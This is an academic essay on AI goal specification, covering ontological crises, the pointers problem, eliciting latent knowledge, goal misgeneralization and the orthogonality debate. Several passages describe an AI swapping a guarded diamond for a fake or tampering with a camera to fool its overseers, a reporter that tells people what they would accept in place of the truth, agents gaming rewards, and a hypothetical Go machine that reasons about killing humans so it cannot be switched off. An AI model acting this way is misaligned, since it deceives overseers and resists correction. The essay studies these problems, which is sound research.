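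A realist can answer with Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation of the agreement. They think words occur together in text largely because the things they refer to occur together in people's experience. For example, "mountain" appears near "trail" because people who go up mountains often follow trails. A chain of causes thus runs from the world, through people, to the network. For dragons, the chain begins with stories instead of animals, but it is a fact about the world that people tell those stories, and the networks correctly reflect how the stories go.

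This reply supports the claim that the shared structure is partly accurate, but making it means giving up the claim that the structure is fundamental. In practice, a similarity score doesn't show whether a chain began with an animal or a story, so someone has to check the source. For dogs, they could leave a camera in a park for a year, and it would record plenty of them.

### The human scale

Another argument is that learners converge only because they all study the world at roughly human scale. People write about chairs and weather, and even their microscopes produce images that a person can look at. A learner of a very different size might need different concepts. For example, when a bacterium stops swimming, the water stops it within less than the width of an atom. An intelligent creature of that size might never think of momentum, because nothing around it would keep moving once the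 pushing stopped.

More data from other scales might not lead learners to a single set of concepts either. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and one theory doesn't always change smoothly into another as the scale changes. For example, sunlight reflecting inside a cup forms a bright curve on the surface of the coffee. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness along that curve, while wave theory predicts a bright but finite band with fine fringes beside it. The idea of a ray is still useful nearly everywhere else, but a learner that worked only with waves might never form it.

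The realist can agree that the concepts a learner needs depend on its scale, but deny that this makes them less objective. A thrown ball keeps moving whether or not a bacterium could notice, and Dennett's gliders would still exist even if a learner didn't need the concept. The theories also constrain one another, since the wave theory predicts where the ray theory will fail and by how much.

This defence limits the convergence claim, because it gives a reason to expect agreement only among learners that interact with the world at the same scales or build instruments to reach them. For example, nobody had seen bacteria until 1676, when Antonie van Leeuwenhoek used a lens he had made to look at water in which he had soaked pepper.

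## Goals defined over a model of the world that changes

Van Leeuwenhoek's discovery of bacteria added to people's picture of the world without disrupting their existing goals. A merchant who wanted more pepper before the discovery still wanted it afterward. A machine could have more trouble if someone had defined its goal in terms of a model of the world that it later replaced.

### An agent that makes diamonds

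The usual example is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms that each bond with four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent's model of the world lists atoms and their bonds, and marks each carbon atom with a 6. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to four other 6s. The agent then discovers protons and neutrons, and later learns that these are patterns in quantum fields. If its new model contains no objects marked 6, the agent has nothing to count towards its old goal.

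Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online encyclopedia article, separates two difficulties. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model. *ontology identification*, a longer copy of the article, expects the second difficulty to arise much sooner, because a learner will probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

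Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensors would avoid both difficulties, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. But an agent that maximises pictures of diamonds on its webcam could succeed by putting a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. De Blanc rejected this approach because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal it receives is a proxy for those effects.

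### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc instead tried to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. Both models are transducers, the machines with hidden states that Cifuentes studied, and both have a finite number of states. For each action x, a model has a table Tˣ of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. It also has a table A of the probability of each observation in each state.

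In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations.

The translation uses a map φ, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. If U₀ is the old utility function, which gives a value to each old state, the value of a new state s is

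U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U₀(o), summed over the old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the opposite direction, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. (He calls it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be an exact inverse.) With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the pair should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

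D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor in the terms for observations, which must be a slip, because tables of those sizes can't be multiplied.)

For example, suppose the agent is at location 5, the right end of the five-location corridor, and steps left. The new model predicts location 4 with probability 1. To simulate the same step with the old model, we use φ to translate location 5 into the old location 4. A step left leads to the old location 3, which ψ translates back as the new location 4 with probability 0.715 and the new location 3 with probability 0.283. The difference between the two predictions adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total.

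De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total. It got stuck in several different local minima, and he reported the best of ten runs.

| New location | Old location, according to φ | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
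| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still aims for the right end, as almost anyone would expect. De Blanc didn't calculate the last column, but it follows from his map. If the goal had been the old location 2, the agent would value the middle of the corridor half as much as the new location 2. This is a compromise between two readings of the goal, "one step from the left end" and "a third of the way along", and nobody had said which one they meant.

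De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. He left open what to do about continuous models, time steps of different lengths and ontologies with more internal structure. The method also depends only on how states behave, not on their names. If a model contained a real diamond and a fake that arose in the same way, looked the same and had the same effects, swapping them wouldn't change the total.

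### An agent that never gives up its atoms

Unlike De Blanc's agent, many theoretical agents can't change models. The designer fixes in advance which worlds such an agent considers possible, and defines its goal over those worlds. Evidence changes how likely the agent thinks each world is but never adds a new one, so an ontological crisis seems impossible.

*Ontology identification* works out what such an agent would do instead. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable explanation of its observations. It then describes a version that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent observes quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms aren't fundamental. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The agent then tries to make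 diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody knows what it would then do in ours.

The agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum physics but gives every quantum universe the same value. It compares two plans, a and b, by calculating

Σ P(w) [U(w, a) − U(w, b)]

over the possible worlds w. If U never varies between quantum worlds, they add nothing to this sum. They could have 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the other 0.1 per cent would still decide every choice.

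The objection is correct that this agent never has a crisis, but the agent's goal still fails. The objection is less relevant to systems that learn their own concepts, because nobody gives a neural network a fixed list of possible worlds, and training can change all the concepts it uses.

But a learner with several levels of description may keep its goal when the lowest level changes. People wanted diamonds for thousands of years before the chemist Smithson Tennant showed in 1797 that they were carbon, and jewellers could keep ordering them as before when physicists discovered the nucleus. According to the article, realistic agents can be expected to have such levels too, but when it was written nobody had proposed a mathematical theory of how to reason with them, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

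### Carrying a concept to another network

Training can change how a network represents something even when the thing itself stays the same. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. An encoder turns images into vectors, and a controller uses the vectors to choose actions. Each training update shifts the vectors slightly, so a fixed formula that read the agent's goal from them would gradually stop working. To address this, the researchers describe each image by its similarity to a set of reference images, whose vectors they average over time to keep them stable. Encoders and controllers trained separately can then work together without retraining. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead maps one encoder's vectors directly onto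 another's.

These cases are easy because the environments differ in things like their colour scheme, and the agent doesn't have to discover that its world contains different kinds of object.

Researchers have also moved concepts between language models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains one method, which uses ordinary text with no concept labels to fit a map between the internal vectors of models A and B:

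h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. If δ is a steering vector for A, its translation for B is Mδ, because δ is a difference between two states and so b cancels. A probe reads a score from the vectors and has to be translated differently. To use A's probe on B, one can convert B's vectors into A's format and then apply the probe, much as de Blanc converts new states into old ones before applying the utility function.

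*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested steering vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, after transferring them from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) transferred concepts from a Gemma model to a Llama model. The transferred vectors could steer the Llama model, but vectors calculated in Llama mostly worked better.

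So some concepts carry over from one network to another. However, these networks are similar, and making a model reply in French is much simpler than making it pursue people's health. And even if concepts translate well on average, the one in a system's goal might not.

### The pointers problem

People's goals also depend on models of the world. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value latent variables in their models, such as whether somebody is happy, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables, not just their estimates. Someone might hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, though they will never find out.

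This makes it hard to learn values by asking people to rank outcomes. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds. In some of them a genocide is taking place, but people notice it only when a picture includes news coverage. If the AI learned from their rankings, it might conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Watching what people do wouldn't be enough either, because people's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers they can't affect.

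Suppose the AI does learn which variables people care about. If it plans with the human model, its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. If it plans with its own, better model, the human variables may not be defined in it. For example, a person might want the ghosts in their house to be happy, but no fact about the world corresponds to the ghosts being happy.

Wentworth thinks many concepts correspond to something in the world. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells it about others. His later theorem about natural latents supports this for concepts that meet its conditions, but it doesn't cover concepts like ghosts, which correspond to nothing real. Demski replied to the original post that no general rule should decide how to handle values about things that don't exist. People have often had to revise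 such values after learning of the mistake, and he thinks an AI should learn how they would want to revise them on reflection.

### Asking what the machine knows

If an AI's model contains the facts that people care about, perhaps people could ask the AI about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. An AI that predicts the video correctly seems to "know" when this happens, so the researchers want to train a part of it, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

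People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. A reporter could do well on those cases in two ways. It could be a direct translator, which finds the facts in the AI's model and expresses them in human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
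|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a fake image | Diamond | No | Yes |

If training includes only cases like the quiet night and the clumsy theft, it gives both reporters the same score. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its complexity doesn't depend on the AI. A direct translator may become more complicated than the simulator as the AI's model grows. The researchers had somewhat more hope for penalising slow reporters, because a direct translator can reuse the AI's calculations.

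The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model and a human's. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification when the AI's model is well-defined and probabilistic. They find examples about atoms and strings useful but don't think such a deep mismatch in physics is likely. They worry more about messy differences, where parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

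Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee that the agent is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an agent reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about these but not about sunshine, which the reports don't record. An agent that answers honestly can therefore earn the same rewards as one that gives answers people would accept.

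Two of the researchers, Everitt and Richens, also wrote the earlier proof that robust agents must learn causal models. Together, the results mean that an agent can be guaranteed to have the relevant knowledge without being guaranteed to report it. But the impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee. It doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network.

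### If the concepts are shared

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth argues that much depends on whether a strong AI shares human concepts. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly right, most human concepts have fairly short translations in the AI's internal language, and there are many possible ways to make it follow instructions or protect people. If the hypothesis fails badly, an AI told to keep humans alive might preserve something that fits only its own idea of a human. Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent to this pessimistic view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to be disastrous.

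Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand". A machine that never experiences effort might instead classify problems by which of its methods solve them. He thinks human values include many such mind-dependent concepts, because people care about pleasure, pain and control over their own lives.

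Another commenter answered that an AI has to model people's values to predict what they do, so it will probably represent those values anyway. This is a good reason to expect an AI that deals with people to have concepts of their values, but as the commenter acknowledged, it gives us no reason to think the AI's own goals will resemble them.

Yudkowsky also objected that even with a good translation, machine learning may be unable to point a system reliably at the goal its builders intend. Wentworth agreed that ordinary training probably wouldn't do it. He has more hope for methods such as finding the part of a system that specifies what the system searches for, and replacing that part's contents with a human concept. That would require shared concepts, as well as a system that has such a part and researchers who can find it.

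### Knowing what people want

A forger has to know what collectors value in a Vermeer, perhaps better than they do, but he doesn't have to value it himself. An AI with a perfect concept of human health could similarly use it to predict what doctors will do, answer exam questions or deceive patients. For the AI to value health, training has to connect the concept to its choices, and a correct reward doesn't ensure this.

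*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), researchers checked whether failures like this came from incompetence. In one game, a mouse had to open chests with keys and could reach at most three chests in the test levels. Some agents collected more keys than they could use, which suggests that they were still competent but pursuing keys for their own sake.

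These experiments don't show whether the agents had a concept of the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more closely which features agents learn to pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, and retrained most of them on a new target. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never had to choose between.

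The agents' choices were largely consistent. The researchers gave each object a score and modelled an agent's chance of choosing one object over another as depending only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

But the agents' goals depended on more than the latest target they had trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the agents were still attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training. When both targets were crosses, the agents learned less about the colour of the second, so reversing the order of training could change what an agent preferred.

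Brown and Young used small networks and simple mazes, so their results may not apply to large language models. The results are still good evidence that a goal can survive a change in training, and that the surviving goal may not be the one the trainers intended.

### Unusual cases

Even an AI that pursues roughly the right concept might fail if it disagrees with people about rare cases. Suppose its concept of diamond is right about 99.9 per cent of the stones in the world but also includes one kind of glass. If a diamond costs £1,000 to make and a piece of the glass costs £1, an agent with £1 million will make a million pieces of glass instead of 1,000 diamonds. The rate of agreement on existing stones is a poor guide because the agent chooses which objects to make and has a reason to choose the ones where the concepts differ. The coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between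 vision and language models is therefore only weak support for the hopeful argument.

Probes for truth show how this could happen in practice. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes that use a language model's internal vectors to distinguish true statements from false ones. On familiar wording, a typical probe ranked a true statement above a false one between 75 and 98 per cent of the time. Superficial changes to the wording made the probes less accurate, even on questions that the model answered correctly. The model may still have a stable concept of truth, because the probe may have found something that only correlates with it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) supports that explanation. Across 16 models, probes that sorted statements into two classes seemed to pick up misleading correlations, and probes with more classes did much better. In either case, a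 system trained to maximise the probe's score could learn to produce the right wording instead of the truth.

The old concept doesn't settle some unusual cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Programmers who defined diamond before anyone knew about neutrons never decided whether carbon-14 should count. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists might agree about every part of the chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. The agent could ask its programmers, but if their definition of "programmer" also mentions carbon atoms, the agent might be unable to find them.

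A procedure that settled such cases correctly would need information about people's values. *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where this information could come from if the procedure had learned only from answers to factual questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. One commenter suggested that the information comes from assuming there is a true boundary. For chimpanzees, that would mean assuming there is a fact about how much they matter, as moral realists believe.

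## Whether objective facts could supply an AI's goals

If there is a fact about how much chimpanzees matter, a capable AI might discover it and treat chimpanzees accordingly, even if its programmers had never thought about them. People might then not need to specify every goal in advance, because the AI would find the right ones itself.

### An argument in four steps

The argument behind this hope goes as follows:

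1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently capable learner would come to know these truths.
3. Anyone who knows what morality requires is moved to do it.
4. So a sufficiently capable AI would act morally, whatever goal it started with.

Critics can reject the argument at any step. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the first three steps together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true but thinks nobody can rule it out.

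| Step | Who denies it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral anti-realists | No moral claim is true independently of what anyone thinks or wants |
| 2 | Moral sceptics | Moral truths may exist, but nobody can know them |
| 3 | Motivational externalists | Someone can know what is right and not care |
| 4 | People who think moral motives can lose | An AI could feel some pull towards what is right and still want something else more |

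The first and third steps both have many supporters. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view behind step 3, and 45 per cent favoured externalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

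Even if the argument works, the outcome it predicts may not be good for humans. Häggström gives the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. If that were the true morality, a perfectly moral AI might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### The orthogonality thesis

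The best-known opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. On this view, an extremely intelligent agent could care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

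The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Or it might become highly intelligent without forming those beliefs, perhaps because understanding moral facts requires some ability that planning doesn't. So Bostrom can accept that there are moral facts, and even that understanding them motivates action, and still deny step 2.

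Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. One of his arguments uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine asks the oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to, then takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent agent with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to say that nobody could build such an oracle.

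A supporter of the four-step argument could reply that an oracle which understood morality would refuse to answer. But any capable agent has to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if people could never use that ability for a bad purpose.

Armstrong also argued against the idea that all superintelligent systems would converge on a few goals. Designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to keep their AI from becoming moral, and convergence would require all of them to fail. And if AIs do tend to lose the goals people give them, accidents and bugs might just as well make their goals more varied.

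Armstrong deliberately left moral realism out of his defence. Philosophers disagree about what it means, and no experiment can currently settle whether it is true, whereas his question about which motivations people could program into an AI was mainly empirical. He also hoped that studying machines would show which kinds of agent can be moved by moral arguments. He asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different from a cruise missile, which nobody expects to refuse to explode on the grounds that people will die.

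That is a sensible way to approach an engineering question, but it doesn't refute step 3. If knowing moral truths necessarily moved an agent to obey them, some of the agents Armstrong describes couldn't exist. According to a note on the online draft, *General purpose intelligence* has the more modest aim of requiring arguments from people who assume that a smart AI would work out the right morality.

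### Whether moral belief motivates by itself

Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be good, which a person or a machine might lack. If externalism is true, an AI might correctly conclude that it would be wrong to turn people into paperclips and still have no motivation to refrain.

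Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Other motives can also outweigh the moral one, as when somebody thinks he ought to wash the dishes but stays on the sofa. The four-step argument therefore needs a very strong internalism, on which moral knowledge motivates every possible agent strongly enough to outweigh any other motives.

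Dung argues that even if internalism were true of every agent, that wouldn't make an AI safe. A professor of ethics might write admired papers and give excellent advice but feel no inclination to do what she says is right. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist but deny that she is making real moral judgements, perhaps because by "wrong" she means only "what other people call wrong". A superintelligent AI could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and an internalist would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

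This is a serious problem for the argument because steps 2 and 3 now need different kinds of knowledge. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, a learner could be good at prediction and planning without knowing any moral truths. Otherwise, a learner could know all of them and not care.

Repairing the argument would require showing that the abilities that make a learner capable also give it moral motives. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this. He thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an AI with high general intelligence might usually respond to moral considerations too, though not necessarily. Dung replies that Railton's evidence concerns the ability to reason about morality, and that an AI could have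 this ability without any wish to use it.

Dung also thinks that current AI research gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including pointless ones. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. But a boat race requires few abilities, and Dung accepts that nobody knows whether a system could learn to do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks if trained on almost any reward.

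### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. It combines the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. They argue that because humans can reflect on their goals and change them, a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

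Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps to conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon see no good reason for this difference. If the machine can think beyond the game to consider its power supply, they argue, it should be able to go further and ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

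Häggström answers that the machine could consider these thoughts without concluding that they are true. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe that. Whether it should accept "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" depends on what "bad" means. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can recognize that the statement is true and still carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

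Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips evaluates whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. In one exception he describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

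Häggström admits that part of this reasoning is circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which anyone who accepts the four-step argument denies. So the distinction between two kinds of intelligence doesn't settle the matter by itself. Müller and Cannon's machine would have to find a reason to change its goal that counted as a reason for the machine itself. Whether moral facts could provide such a reason is the question at issue in the dispute about internalism.

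Some philosophers build good goals into the meaning of "intelligent". Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however efficient it is. This definition does little to predict whether machines will be dangerous, because Bostrom could give up the word "intelligent" and say that a system can be very powerful while failing to respond to moral reasons. But Wright and Sparks are mainly recommending what engineers should build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to find out what people want and help them get it. Wright and Sparks point out that people sometimes want bad things, and think a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are good.

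### Goals that an AI has to learn

The thesis may be wrong because it assumes that programmers can simply insert a goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether paperclips too small or flimsy to hold paper do. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

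However, it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. To decide that one version of the goal is better than another, the AI needs a standard, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Petersen's answer is that the standard could be coherence. The AI would look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any one belief or desire as beyond revision. (Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, still lists the learning of final values as a philosophical problem.)

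Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the AI towards ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. Because software can copy and alter itself, the agent would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carries on its project. In the same way, it would see itself as carrying on the project of its designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Since there is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and everybody else's, it would try to reconcile the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

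The weakest step is from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them. People know that natural selection favoured bodies and desires that led to more offspring, but many of them use contraception without feeling incoherent. It also seems possible to be coherent and cruel. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently tries to cause as much suffering as he can. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical. That is about what one would expect from a long chain of plausible steps, since six independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, would all hold about 26 per cent of the time. He also accepts that the argument fails for any goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making copies of one precisely described piece of wire.

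Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks people usually get through ontological crises because they don't have a single fixed goal. A person's brain contains many partly separate processes, including imitations of other people's points of view. These processes conflict and merge, so a person's values can shift along with their beliefs.

If all minds that survive such crises work like this, an AI capable of revolutionary science would also have to let its values change. An AI rigid enough to want paperclips forever would be bad at science, and people could probably stop it. Gillis suspects that the values of more flexible minds might gradually converge on a few values, such as keeping as many options open as possible.

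His argument gives some reason to doubt that all goals are equally stable, though Bostrom's thesis doesn't claim that they are. But it assumes that the human way of surviving such crises is the only one. An AI with several levels of description might keep its goal, as jewellers went on wanting diamonds. Armstrong also points out that great scientists have had very different morals, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, so doing revolutionary science doesn't seem to lead people to one set of values. An AI's goals could also drift without becoming good. Gillis concedes that an AI might drift from paperclips to some stranger goal before it becomes dangerous.

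Häggström describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. An AI's goals might have a limited number of stable end points, more than one but fewer than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Designers would then have to work out which end points were acceptable and give the AI initial goals close enough to an acceptable one that they would settle there.

### Whether "good" means the same thing to every mind

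Participants in this debate have assumed that an AI and its makers could mean the same thing by "good". Some realists, including Richard Boyd, explained such shared meaning by saying that "good" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word as they do, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons questioned this popular account in a series of papers from the early 1990s.

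Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" as we do, to praise actions and decide what to do. Suppose that people's use of "right" is causally regulated on Earth by whether an action has the best consequences, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether it follows certain duties. If a visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to save five strangers from injury, and a local says it is wrong, they seem to disagree. But on the causal account, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, so both could be speaking truly.

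Training could likewise cause two AIs to use "good" for different properties. Both might then know every truth about what they call good and still choose opposite actions. Each would satisfy step 2 in its own language, but they wouldn't converge.

Some realists reply with reference magnetism, the idea that words tend to refer to natural properties. Mark van Roojen (2006) proposed this reply, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed it in 2016. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, people on both planets refer to it despite their different habits, and at least one side is wrong about which actions have it. This explains the disagreement well. However, if a property's naturalness depends on how briefly it can be defined in terms of physics, as Lewis thought, it is hard to believe that any moral property is natural enough. Defenders therefore need another measure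 of naturalness, on which ethics has natural properties of its own.

Matti Eklund raised a further problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose another community uses a concept, "ought\*", to decide what to do, just as we use "ought", but "ought\*" applies to different actions. If we ask which concept we ought to use, we have already used ours, and they could ask the same question with theirs. This is like Dasgupta's challenge about "shmatural" properties, except that here the choice of concept affects how people act.

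Eklund considers the reply that a concept's role fixes what it refers to, so that any concept that settles what to do must refer to the same thing as "ought". Two communities could then never use such concepts to refer to different things. The reply is attractive to a realist, but it has an odd consequence for a machine that uses "ought" to decide how to make paperclips. The machine's word would refer to what it really ought to do, but the machine would be wrong about nearly everything the word applies to. It could make excellent predictions without ever correcting the mistake. If the reply is wrong, the machine might not be making a mistake, because in its own terms it does exactly what it ought\* to do.

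### What language models prefer

Researchers can't observe moral facts, but they can check whether more capable systems have more similar preferences. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

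They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to a model's answers using

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models gave more coherent answers. One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent.

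Two models could each have coherent preferences and still rank the same options in opposite orders. But Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' utilities and found that the more capable models had more similar ones, which they call utility convergence. On the face of it, someone who accepted the four-step argument would predict this.

The measurements warrant caution. The researchers mostly recorded stated preferences, and a model's answer to a question may not match what it does when it controls something. They also made models choose between two options, which may reveal a slight leaning that would never otherwise affect a model's behaviour. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revisited a related finding, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and her colleagues also let the model say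 that it had no preference, it usually did.

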